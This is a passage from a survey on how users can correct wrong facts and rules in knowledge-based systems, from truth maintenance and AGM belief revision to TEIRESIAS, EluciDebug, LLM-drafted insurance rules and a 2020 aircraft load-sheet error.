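The robot has also recorded that the pallet under the crate weighs 20 kg, and has added this to the crate's 80 kg to get 100 kg for the loaded pallet. The problem solver has recorded the reverse calculation too, that 100 kg less 20 kg makes 80 kg. Now the worker deletes the crate's weight. If the system only checked whether each statement had some valid justification, the crate's weight and the total would support each other, and both would remain. Doyle illustrates the problem with the equation x + y = 4, in which each unknown can be computed from the other. His system therefore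 requires well-founded support, a chain of reasons that never loops back to the statement it supports.

A figure can also remain after a deletion because another source supports it. If the shipping papers also give 80 kg, the node stays in when the worker deletes the clerk's entry. This is correct, but unless the display shows her the shipping papers, she will probably think that the system ignored the deletion.

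Wrong inputs are harder to correct when the system resolves a contradiction without a user. Suppose the crate passes over a floor scale that reads 30 kg. The system assumes that the scale is accurate unless someone has reported a fault, so it now has two incompatible weights. Doyle's system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and gives one up, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. It treats everything else as correct, including the clerk's 80 kg, which was entered as a fact. The only assumption it can find is that the scale is accurate, so it drops that assumption and keeps the wrong weight. Designers can avoid this by storing typed figures as assumptions too, accepted unless someone disputes them. The system would then have two assumptions it could give up, but still no good way to choose between them.

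Doyle lists explanation among the uses of his system, since the records it uses to withdraw a conclusion also let it show a user the reasons for that conclusion. He suggests leaving low-level steps out of the main explanation and including them in a more detailed one.

### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, kept Doyle's justifications and added a label to each node, listing the sets of assumptions from which the node's statement follows. He had worked on software for troubleshooting electronic circuits. Such software starts by assuming that every component works, then has to find the false assumption. Comparing several incompatible possibilities helps with this, but Doyle's system could represent only one consistent state at a time.

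For the robot, let A be the assumption that the clerk's weight is right, B that the posted limit is right, and C that the service notice is current.

| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| The crate is too heavy for the lift | {A, B} |
| Store the crate on the bottom shelf | {A} |
| Use the ramp | {A, B} and {C} |
| Allow four minutes for the trip | {A, B} and {C} |

A label lists only the smallest sets that suffice. The ramp also follows from A, B and C together, but the label omits that set because C is enough. To find out what the robot can conclude without the weight, the system checks which labels contain a set made up only of the remaining assumptions, B and C. The ramp still follows because its label contains {C}, but "too heavy" does not. The system doesn't have to work anything out again. A user could therefore see what a deletion would do before she makes it, including that the ramp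 would still follow without A or without C, but not without both. In Doyle's system she would have to make the change and look at the result, and de Kleer complains that such systems have no good way back to an earlier state.

The conflict with the scale is easier to handle here. If D is the assumption that the scale is accurate, the system records that A and D can't both hold and removes any set containing both from every label. Conclusions that depend on only one of them remain available, so the robot can keep working before anyone has settled which weight is right.

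The drawback is that the number of possible sets of assumptions grows quickly. With 20 assumptions there are more than a million, and labels can grow very large in bad cases even though they list only the smallest sets. De Kleer concedes that his method doesn't suit every task. It is built to find all solutions, so a program that needs only one has to do extra work to stop it from finding the rest.

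### What "that is wrong" leaves open

Both systems can trace the effects of withdrawing an entry, but the user still has to say which entry to withdraw. Often she objects to a conclusion and has no idea which entry is to blame. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the standard theory of such changes in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. In AGM, a body of beliefs K is a belief set, which already contains everything that follows from it. Writing Cn for "all the logical consequences of", K = Cn(K). The theory has three operations:

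- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and whatever then follows: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). The result may be contradictory.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up enough of K that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever it must to stay consistent.

The Levi identity, which bears the name of the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision by the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, a system first retracts enough facts that "not p" no longer follows from the rest, then adds p. The van's driver followed this order when she retracted the figure of 15 tons before asserting 5 tons.

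The choice arises in contraction. Suppose the worker doesn't know about the clerk's mistake and tells the robot only that the crate isn't too heavy for the lift. The robot had concluded that it was too heavy from the weight, the limit, and the rule that a load above the limit is too heavy. Giving up any one of these is enough, so there are three minimal answers. If she objects to "use the ramp" instead, the system has to break two chains of reasons. The first contains the weight, the limit, the rule about heavy loads, and the rule that heavy crates go by the ramp. The second contains the servicing and the rule that crates go by the ramp during servicing. Breaking one link in each chain gives 4 × 2 = 8 minimal answers.

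Logic alone doesn't determine which of them to choose. AGM uses a selection function to pick the best of the largest sets that could remain, then keeps only what those sets have in common. If the system applied this to its stored entries and rated the three answers about the lift as equally good, it would drop the weight, the limit and the rule, losing two sound entries to remove a bad one.

Ranking what the robot knows helps. *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases*, by Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj, separates what an agent observes or hears from its general knowledge about the world, whereas earlier approaches gave every item the same status. The rule about heavy loads is general knowledge, so it could rank above the weight and the limit. Those two would still be tied, because somebody told the robot both.

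The system could also ask the worker. Wolff (2023), in *Using Non-Monotonic Logics to Create a Dynamic Framework for a Behavior Support*, plans a logic for programs that help people with goals such as exercising more, and wants the program to raise conflicts with the user and resolve them together. The worker may not be able to answer, though. If she objected because she saw a colleague take the crate up in the lift, the colleague may have ignored the limit, in which case every entry is correct.

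### Stated beliefs and their consequences

AGM contraction has to satisfy several postulates. Two of them are easy to accept: p must be gone afterwards (unless it is a logical truth, which nothing can remove), and contraction must not add anything. The recovery postulate is more controversial. It requires that if the system gives up p and then adds p again, everything it had before comes back:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

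Recovery is meant to prevent contraction from discarding more than necessary. But suppose the worker withdraws "the crate weighs more than 50 kg" because the clerk's figure was for another crate. The system must also withdraw the belief that the crate weighs exactly 80 kg, since that implies it weighs more than 50. An hour later, a pressure sensor shows that the crate weighs more than 50 kg. By recovery, the system must again believe that it weighs exactly 80 kg, although the only source for that number is a record about a different crate.

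This happens because a belief set contains every consequence of its beliefs. Anything that implies "the crate weighs 80 kg" also implies "if the crate weighs more than 50 kg, it weighs 80 kg". Nobody stated that conditional, but recovery requires the system to keep it, and the sensor reading then restores the belief that the crate weighs 80 kg. Sven Ove Hansson made the same objection using the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel. If the reader later hears from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child, that shouldn't restore both earlier beliefs.

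Hansson argued for revising a belief base, the finite collection of statements that somebody put in. The system then keeps a conclusion only if it can still derive it from the statements that remain. This also solves the robot's original problem. In a belief set, "too heavy for the lift" is a member like any other. If the worker contracts by "the crate weighs 80 kg", "too heavy" may stay, because contraction is meant to keep as much as possible and "too heavy" doesn't imply that the weight is 80 kg. With a belief base, the system loses the conclusion when it loses the reason for it, as Doyle's system does.

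Makinson defended recovery by arguing that the counterexamples rely on knowing which beliefs justified others, and a bare belief set does not record this. That seems right as a point of logic, but a user who wants to correct a system needs that information. Makinson also showed that dropping recovery does not change which revisions the Levi identity can produce, so the dispute matters only when a user deletes something without replacing it.

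Bases also have a weakness, because the result depends on how people divided up what they entered. Nebel, Wölfl and Hué raise this question in their teaching slides by comparing a base that contains two statements, a and b, with one that contains the single statement "a and b". The two are logically equivalent, but if the system learns that a is false, it can keep b in the first case and has to drop the whole entry in the second. In the warehouse, someone who deletes the weight from the single record "crate 17: 80 kg, dock 4" would also lose the dock. Separate fields take the designer very little work and make small corrections possible.

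### A mistake or a change

A system may withdraw the fact that a crate weighs 80 kg because the crate never weighed that much, or because somebody has since unpacked half of it. Katsuno and Mendelzon showed in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (a chapter in a 1992 volume edited by Gärdenfors) that these cases call for different operations. The first calls for revision, which incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. The second calls for update, which brings the knowledge base into line with a world that has changed, as when a firm raises an employee's salary by 5%. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to fit update.

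Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two crates, one red and one blue, is on the loading dock, but it doesn't know which. It then learns that the red crate is there. If this information comes from a camera and nobody has moved anything, the blue crate must be elsewhere. If it comes from a colleague who has just carried the red crate there, the blue crate may already have been on the dock, so both could be there now.

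Revision keeps the possibilities that agree with the new information, so "only blue" drops out and "only red" remains. Update works out what each possibility would become after the change, so "only red" stays as it is and "only blue" becomes "both". Katsuno and Mendelzon used a book and a magazine to show the same difference, and Aravanis (2021) credits them with showing that AGM revision gives unreasonable results in that example.

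A wrong input therefore calls for revision, and an outdated fact calls for update. For the crate, both leave the same current weight, say 40 kg, but as with the flood report and the van's height, they differ in which past decisions were mistaken. Suppose the lift is working, the clerk entered 80 kg at 8:00, and the worker corrected it to 40 kg at 14:00. The robot moved the crate by the ramp at 9:00, 10:00, 12:00 and 13:00. If the 80 was a typing error, all four detours were unnecessary, and anything else based on the figure, such as a freight charge, was wrong too. If somebody unpacked half the crate at 11:00, the trips at 9:00 and 10:00 were right and only the later two need review. Separating these trips requires knowing that the fact stopped being true at 11:00, which a log that records only the correction at 14:00 won't show.

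Truth maintenance can help find decisions that relied on a withdrawn fact if the system keeps those decisions and their justifications after carrying them out. When a conclusion loses its support, the system retracts it, but this doesn't undo actions already taken, such as moving a crate up a ramp.

Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, object to how Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision from update. They argue that revision allows the world to change as long as the truth values of the statements about it don't. If a block is moved after time 0, "at time 0 the block is on the table" stays true, even though "the block is on the table" may become false. If the robot stored "the crate weighed 80 kg at 8:00", unpacking the crate later would leave that statement true, and the system would give up only the assumption that the weight had stayed the same.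 If the weight had been mistyped, the dated statement itself would be false. A system that dated its facts could therefore handle both faults by revision and still tell them apart.

They also point out that update always explains an observation by a recent change. This is a hazard for any correction tool that treats every user entry as an update. If the worker enters 40 kg to fix the clerk's error, the system treats the crate as having just lost half its weight, and the morning's mistaken decisions still count as correct. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), an earlier paper of theirs, concludes that this kind of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. A simpler safeguard is to offer the user two options, "this was never true" and "this is no longer true", and to ask for a time with the second.

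### Should the user's correction always win?

AGM revision always accepts the new statement, as its success postulate requires. This suits a worker standing next to the crate but is a poor fit for someone who misremembers or wants to get around a limit.

*Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) examines how to revise what is known about a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, when users respond to its explanations. This knowledge consists of cases whose classification is known and general rules that other methods have extracted to explain the classifier's behaviour. The user's feedback is also a rule, and how far the system should trust it depends on the stage the classifier has reached. When a developer is debugging the classifier, the developer's feedback should override the stored knowledge. When a small group is evaluating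 it before release, the two should carry similar weight. Once it is in commercial use with many users, the stored knowledge should take priority.

Three weaker versions of success can apply to the stages where the user's feedback doesn't automatically take priority. Relative success lets the system either accept all of the feedback or change nothing. Weak success requires the system to accept feedback that is consistent with its knowledge base. Proxy success requires the system to accept at least part of the feedback.

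Weak success guarantees that the system accepts a missing fact, but not a correction, because a correction contradicts something the system already holds. A system that offered only weak success could therefore reject every correction. Proxy success also has a loophole. If the worker enters 30 kg, the robot could accept only "the crate weighs 30 or 80 kg", a weaker claim than hers that already follows from the 80 kg it holds. Rago and Martinez worry that partial acceptance could also introduce bias if a system applied a user's rule only to some of the people it covers, such as an ethnic minority.

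They also discuss protecting part of the base from feedback, such as a set of cases curated to be unbiased. Wolff reaches a similar position from the user's side. She wants people to be able to add, change and delete what a support agent knows. In her example of an agent for people with diabetes, however, users may change the kind of exercise and the schedule but may not delete the goal of being active.

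Rago and Martinez analyze postulates, without an experiment on users, and leave constructing the operators to later work. They treat each piece of feedback as a single rule and each interaction as independent. More important for scrutability, the changes they describe apply only to the logical description of the classifier. Repeated feedback can make this description diverge from the classifier itself, and they suggest measuring the distance between them as a sign that the classifier needs retraining. Until it is retrained, a user could see her correction in the explanation while the classifier went on deciding as before.

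The robot's case suggests judging a correction by what could happen if it is wrong, rather than by who makes it. If the worker enters a weight that is too high, the robot may take the ramp unnecessarily, but if she enters one that is too low, it may overload the lift. The robot could therefore accept any increase at once, but wait for the floor scale before acting on a decrease. De Kleer's labels would let it keep both figures while it waits. It should also show the worker that it is still acting on 80 kg, because she will otherwise assume that her correction has taken effect.

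## Correcting rules and learned associations: TEIRESIAS and EluciDebug

The van's driver and the warehouse worker each had a false fact to remove. A system can also reach a wrong conclusion from correct facts, because one of its rules is wrong or missing. A rule is harder to correct than a fact because it applies to cases the user has never seen, and because experts often follow rules they have never put into words.

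MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to work out which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and to recommend antibiotics. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules whose conclusions could identify one, then tried to establish their conditions, asking the doctor for whatever it couldn't infer.

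Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces a style of explanation to two of MYCIN's commands, WHY and HOW. If MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, then type it again to see what that rule was for. HOW showed the rules and answers that had produced a conclusion.

Neither command gave the reason for a rule. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason, so a doctor who didn't know it could easily have thought the rule was a mistake.

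### Finding a missing rule

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS so that a medical expert could correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) argues that experts find it hard to say in general what knowledge about patients a program needs. They find it easier to look at one case the program got wrong, along with the facts and rules it used, and say what they know that is missing from the program.

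His example is a session from 18 December 1975. MYCIN had diagnosed primary bacteremia, an infection of the blood, and named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* didn't belong on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS let him choose between finding the fault himself, being guided to it, and leaving it for later, and he chose guidance. In *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a longer account of the session, the expert had already found the same fault on his own with the explanation commands.

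TEIRESIAS started with the organism that shouldn't have appeared and displayed Rule 184, which had produced it. The table includes the other rules that came up.

| Rule | Main conditions | Conclusion | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | Category of organism unknown; Gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.3) | Applied |
| 50 | The same kind of rod; patient caught the infection in hospital | Category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.7) | Failed: not caught in hospital |
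| 116 | Gram stain (a dye test for bacteria) unknown; infant with meningitis | Category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.33) | Failed: Gram stain known |
| 383 (new) | Primary bacteremia; sample from a normally sterile site; bacteria entered through the gut | Category is Enterobacteriaceae (0.8) | Applied |

The expert accepted Rule 184 but said that its first condition should have been false, because MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. When TEIRESIAS asked which category, he answered Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The program then displayed Rules 50 and 116, which could have established this, and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert said that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, which meant that a rule was missing.

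The expert typed a rule in English with two conditions, that the infection was primary bacteremia and that the sample came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS interpreted the text by keywords and misread the two conditions as four. It then translated its version back into English for his approval, so he noticed the error and fixed it with a few editing commands.

Next, the program compared the new rule with its model of similar rules, a statistical summary it had compiled from six existing rules about the category. Rules of this kind that mentioned the infection and the site usually also mentioned the portal of entry, where the bacteria got into the body. TEIRESIAS proposed adding the condition that the bacteria had entered through the gut, as they had in this patient. The expert agreed, but declined a second suggestion to name the organism too.

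Finally, TEIRESIAS asked him why he had added the rule. It stored his reason with his name, the date and the patient's number, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes come across old rules that made little sense to them. Then it reran the case with the case's saved answers, and MYCIN now named *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The new rule had removed three errors, because establishing the category stopped Rule 184 from applying and allowed another rule to infer the two missing organisms.

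If the expert had simply deleted Rule 184, *Pseudomonas* would have disappeared too. But the other two organisms would still have been missing, and MYCIN would have lost a sound rule for patients whose category it really couldn't establish.

### How far the new rule reaches

The condition about the gut limits Rule 383 to infections that entered there. Without it, the rule would cover any portal of entry. Davis calls the suggestion a plausible guess and concedes that the right condition may be more general. Rerunning the case couldn't help the expert decide whether to keep the condition, because both versions of the rule give the same result for this patient.

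The models of similar rules are useful only if the existing rules are correct and resemble the ones that experts will add later. When TEIRESIAS interprets a typed rule, it gives more weight to the model's predictions than to the words. Davis admits that it may therefore persist in a wrong interpretation.

Davis's session demonstrates the method but is weak evidence that doctors could use it. He had created the fault by deleting a rule, which guaranteed that a single rule would fix it, and the stored record lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the replacement. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, reports that the collaborating infectious disease specialists never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS. The builders still considered the experiment highly successful because it showed that working from a specific case focuses an expert's attention. They reused much of TEIRESIAS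 in EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN for building advisory programs in other fields.

The same chapter qualifies two of the builders' early assumptions. The first was that experts could always write a new rule without examining the others, but some did better when they could see similar rules, mostly because it was hard to choose a certainty factor without a comparison. The second was that experts could ignore how MYCIN combined its rules, but they sometimes had to know this to foresee what a new rule would do.

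After a correction, TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had prompted it. MYCIN's builders had a more thorough way of catching side effects, since a programmer could run a library of old cases overnight after a change and discuss any problems with the expert.

### Correcting what a program has learned

Experts correcting MYCIN could point to a rule, but a program that learns to sort email from examples has only numbers for how strongly each word suggests each folder. Users normally correct such a program by moving a message to the right folder, which doesn't explain why the message belongs there. If Alice moves an email about hockey from her colleague Bob to her sports folder, she wants the program to associate hockey with that folder, but it may associate Bob with it instead.

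The example of Alice comes from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, who built EluciDebug, a prototype that lets users correct the word associations directly. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had already proposed the general idea that the program explains a prediction to the user and the user explains the correction back. The 2015 paper added two sets of principles.

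Under the principles of explainability, an explanation should be sound and complete but shouldn't overwhelm the user. It is sound if what it says about the system is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. These aims can conflict. If a neural network is explained as if it were a decision tree, the explanation is easier to follow but no longer sound. Mentioning only ten of the 10,000 words a classifier uses makes the explanation incomplete. EluciDebug reduces the conflict by using a simple classifier that starts with only ten words.

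The principles of correctability are that users should be able to act on the explanation itself, reverse any change, rely on the system to honour their feedback, and see the effect of even a small correction. EluciDebug's chart shows two bars for each word, one per folder. Users can drag a bar up or down, add or remove words, and undo as many of these changes as they like. Arrows mark where the program's confidence has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

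### One word, several predictions

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as separate evidence. For a folder c and a message d, it computes

Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) × the product of Pr(w | c)^f over the words w in the message

where Pr(c) is the share of training messages in that folder and f is the number of times the word occurs in the message. The probability of a word in a folder is

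Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all words)

Here F counts how often the word appears in the folder's training messages, and p is a small extra count, usually 1, that keeps an unseen word's probability from being zero. When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug increases p, as though the word had appeared more often.

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders contain equal numbers of training messages, and each folder has 15 words in total, drawn from a vocabulary of five. "Penalty" appears once in each folder, so the classifier treats it as neutral. A user who knows that the word suggests hockey raises its extra count for that folder from 1 to 6.

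| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Pr in hockey, before | Pr in hockey, after | Pr in baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| season | 3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| tickets | 5 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ice | 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| pitcher | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

For a message containing "penalty" and "season", the hockey score was 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 and the baseball score was 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030, so the classifier chose baseball with 60% confidence. After the change, the hockey score was 0.28 × 0.16 = 0.045, and the classifier chose hockey. The change also affected the scores of other messages.

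| Words in the message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| penalty, season | baseball, 60% | hockey, 60% |
| penalty, season, tickets | baseball, 56% | hockey, 59% |
| penalty, pitcher | baseball, 86% | baseball, 73% |
| tickets | hockey, 55% | baseball, 51% |

The last message moves to baseball even though it doesn't contain "penalty", because a folder's word probabilities must add up to 1. When "penalty" gets a larger share in hockey, every other word gets a smaller one. If the first, second and last messages are all about hockey, the user has fixed two errors and caused a new one.

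Moving messages between folders has side effects too. If the user had filed the second message under hockey instead, the classifier would have counted "penalty", "season" and "tickets" as further evidence for hockey.

As a user files more messages, F grows and a fixed p would matter less. EluciDebug therefore adjusts p to keep it in proportion, which preserves the influence of the user's correction. As a result, more training messages won't dilute a mistaken correction either.

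### Seventy-seven people and two sports

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, which share words such as "player" and "team". The program started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, which they could correct only by filing messages.

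The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the messages the classifier puts in a folder that belong there with the share of that folder's messages that it finds.

| Average per participant | Full version | Filing only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per corrective action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
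| Final F1 with every word in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full version added about 35 words on average, removed 8 and adjusted the weights of 18. They threw out most of the ten words the program started with. Each of their corrections improved the classifier about twice as much as one from the other group, and they finished with more accurate classifiers.

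However, the filing-only version was always limited to ten automatically chosen words, while people with the full version could add more. The researchers later recalculated the results using every word in the messages each participant had filed. The filing-only version still gained less per action (0.65% against 0.97%), but its final score rose to 0.94, above the full version's. Its users had filed almost four times as many messages, and for the same number of actions they never did better than the other group.

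The word controls may have discouraged people from filing messages. Three participants with the full version filed none, while the least active person in the other group filed 56. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that a mixture of word controls and filing may be best where messages are easy to sort, and that the program may then need to remind users that filing helps.

Understanding also improved, but mainly of how the classifier used less obvious words. After the task, participants looked at three training messages about swimming and tennis, then predicted how a classifier would sort twelve new ones and gave reasons. The researchers graded only the reasons. Both groups did well with obvious words. With words that appeared in the training messages but weren't plainly about either sport, the full-version group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the filing-only group averaged 2.8. The full-version group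 could see a chart of important words during this test, so the difference partly reflects their ability to read the chart as well as what they had learned.

Neither group understood that the classifier also favours the folder with more messages. The full version explained this with a bar graph, yet the average score on questions about it was 1.8 out of 8, and most people in both groups got none of them right. People who understood the classifier better tended to end up with better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

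### When corrections make a model worse

Kulesza and colleagues wanted every correction to be reversible because users' feedback can make predictions worse. They cite their own 2010 study and three experiments that Simone Stumpf and colleagues published in 2009 as examples. In another study they cite, users had trouble working out which of a classifier's many words to adjust.

EluciDebug addresses this risk mainly through its interface. People form ideas about how a program works even without explanations, and those ideas are then often wrong. EluciDebug shows how it uses each word and marks every prediction that a correction has just changed. The user in the example above would see at once that the message about tickets had moved, whereas a TEIRESIAS user would have to wait for another patient. But somebody who has just fixed two messages may not check whether a third should have moved.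 The results are also averages, which can hide participants whose word changes did more harm than good.

The results also depend on the task. Filing worked well because hockey and baseball messages are easy to tell apart and there were more than a thousand of them. Alice has only a few emails from Bob, and the hockey season may end before she has enough to train the program, so a few well-chosen words would probably help her more than filing. She also decides which folder is right, so she can hardly be wrong about the goal. MYCIN's experts didn't have that advantage, because a doctor can be wrong about which organism is causing an infection.

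### Checking rules that a language model wrote

Language models can now draft explicit rules from a document, leaving the expert to check them. *ATA: Autonomous Trustworthy Agents* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) tried this with insurance. A language model translates a policy's terms and conditions into formal logic once, before any claims arrive. For each claim, a smaller model then extracts the people and facts, such as that Alice is Bob's sister. A theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, decides whether the policy covers the claim. If the claim is covered, the prover can list a minimal set of rules and facts that proves it.

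Peer and Stabinger corrected the rules for travel insurance by comparing them with the policy's text, without consulting the test claims. They found three kinds of fault:

- The model had left out some clauses. Adding them raised accuracy by 4.71 percentage points.
- Some clauses needed terms that the model hadn't defined. Adding these terms raised it by 4.82 points.
- Some definitions were ambiguous. Sharpening them raised it by 4.70 points.

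The corrections raised overall accuracy from 72.94% to 87.17%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76.50% when it judged the claims directly, so the system outperformed it only with the corrections. The corrections also raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points when the system ran on three other language models.

Those gains are large, but the system's designers made the corrections themselves and tested them only on travel insurance, with data that isn't public. The 72.94% score doesn't correspond to a whole number of the travel set's 130 claims, so it may come from a smaller selection. The comparison with Gemini is also uneven, because nobody made corrections for Gemini.

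Reading every rule lets an expert find faults before they affect anyone, whereas TEIRESIAS needed a wrong diagnosis to start from. Reading the rules worked here because the expert could compare them with a written policy of 20 to 50 pages. MYCIN's experts had no such document for much of what they knew. Checking the rules doesn't catch errors in the facts that the smaller model extracts from each claim, and Peer and Stabinger warn that bias can still enter at that step.

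They infer from the separate gains that the rules are independent and that an expert can correct each one in isolation. MYCIN's builders made a similar assumption and had to qualify it. For example, if a policy excludes cousins from its definition of a relative and an expert adds this exclusion, the change affects every rule that mentions relatives, including any the expert hasn't reread. The gains in average accuracy don't show whether some claims went from right to wrong.

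If the prover can't prove that a claim is covered, the system treats it as not covered, so it can reject a valid claim when a clause is missing from the translation. The policyholder can't add the clause and depends on the insurer's expert to do it. Peer and Stabinger suggest that a refusal could trigger a review by a person, who would see a counterexample from the prover. The counterexample describes a situation where all the stored rules hold but the claim isn't covered. The reviewer would still have to go back to the policy itself to find the missing clause.

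## Wrong inputs in aircraft: an underestimated load and a faulty sensor

The planner that stored a van's weight as 15 tons sent its driver on a detour, and she could correct the figure with two typed commands. Pilots also depend on figures they haven't measured, usually with less time and fewer ways to question them. In July 2020, a British holiday jet took off about 1.2 tonnes heavier than the weight in its paperwork, with almost no effect. In October 2018, a sensor on an Indonesian airliner read about 21 degrees too high, and all 189 people on board died.

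Neither aircraft had a knowledge base in the full sense. One error arose in a reservation system that added up passengers' weights. The other triggered a flight control function that moved part of the tail when a reading passed a threshold. Programmers had written the rules into the software, and the pilots could not look them up, dispute them or retract anything. The two incidents show what happens when people correct an automatic action while the wrong input behind it stays in place. Because both involved conventional automation, we can't tell from them whether a scrutable system would have done better.

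### Thirty-eight women counted as children

On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 (registration G-TAWG) left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined the flight in *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021). The pilots calculated their take-off settings from a load sheet, which lists the weight on board. Its passenger figures were based on standard weights that the reservation system assigned at check-in, 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child.

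The airline had recently upgraded this system. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" is a child's title and "Ms" a woman's, so the upgraded system checked in women with the title "Miss" as children. The load sheet therefore understated each woman's weight by 34 kg. The AAIB counts 38 such women on this flight, which would make the shortfall 38 × 34 = 1,292 kg, but it gives 1,244 kg and doesn't explain the difference. The load sheet put the take-off weight at 64,889 kg, about 1.9% below the actual weight of 64,889 + 1,244 = 66,133 kg.

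The titles were correct, since many British women use "Miss", but the rule that turned a title into an age was wrong. The load sheet contained only the results of that rule, so the pilots received a wrong weight as input.

The crew could compare the load sheet with the flight plan, which had predicted a take-off weight of 66,495 kg. They noticed that the load sheet's weight was 1,606 kg lower and that it listed 65 children instead of the expected 29. If the 36 extra children were really adult women, the difference of 34 kg per passenger would account for 1,224 kg, or about three quarters of the gap. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible. He had seen passengers cancel and change trips at short notice in the run-up to the airline's pandemic shutdown, and differences between planned and actual weights were common anyway.

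The load sheet was also unusual in giving actual weights for 150 of the 185 bags, though this was allowed. The captain checked the fuel for taxiing as well, and these figures were all in order. After a brief discussion, the pilots accepted the load sheet, although the prediction they set aside was only 362 kg too high.

Each pilot then calculated the take-off settings separately, which can catch a typing mistake but not an error in the load sheet they both used. The airline also required a new load sheet when late changes altered the weight by more than 500 kg. The shortfall was more than twice that, but the rule could help only if somebody knew about the shortfall.

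### What the missing weight changed

A heavier aircraft needs more thrust and higher take-off speeds. The pilots set thrust by N1, the speed of an engine's fan as a percentage of a reference speed.

| Take-off weight | Wind used in the calculation | Thrust required (N1) |
|---|---|---|
| 64,889 kg (load sheet) | 5-knot tailwind | 88.3%, which the pilots used |
| 66,133 kg (actual) | 5-knot tailwind | 88.9% |
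| 66,133 kg (actual) | calm | 88.2% |

With the correct weight, the take-off speeds would also have been one knot higher. The reported wind was calm, but the pilots had used a slight tailwind in their calculation because the wind was light and variable. This raised the thrust slightly more than the missing weight lowered it. The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised the safety of the flight.

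The pilots had added this margin for the wind and did not know they needed it for the weight. The missing 1,244 kg raised the required thrust by 0.6 percentage points, so the remaining 0.1 points would have covered roughly another 200 kg, or six more women counted as children. The AAIB gives thrust only to a tenth of a point, so the actual number of women could be anywhere from zero to about twelve.

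### Correcting bookings and correcting the program

The airline had known about the fault for eleven days. On 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, a flight dispatcher and a systems manager noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check found two more. Staff began changing "Miss" to "Ms" for every adult woman booked on upcoming flights. Two teams later shared the work, correcting bookings for the next day's flights each afternoon and evening and checking again in the morning where possible. The airline also asked check-in staff to look out for women shown as children, at first only as a recommendation.

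Each of these changes corrected one booking without changing the rule, so the system still treated the next woman who booked as "Miss" as a child. The teams had to keep finding the same error for as long as the rule remained.

On 17 July, the programmers introduced software that changed the titles automatically. This removed much of the manual work but left the faulty rule for interpreting the titles in place. The software presumably had another way to tell that a passenger was an adult, such as a date of birth. If so, the system could have used that information, instead of the title, to assign the weight. The software also could not change a booking once the passenger had checked in.

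Neither remedy covered G-TAWG's flight. The 17th was a Friday, and the teams didn't work over the weekend. Online check-in for the Tuesday morning flight opened early on Monday, 24 hours before departure. Once a woman checked in as "Miss", the software could no longer change her title. A programmer was also modifying the software that Monday, and the AAIB could not rule out that this had stopped it from working. Two more of the airline's aircraft left with inaccurate load sheets on the same day, for the same reason.

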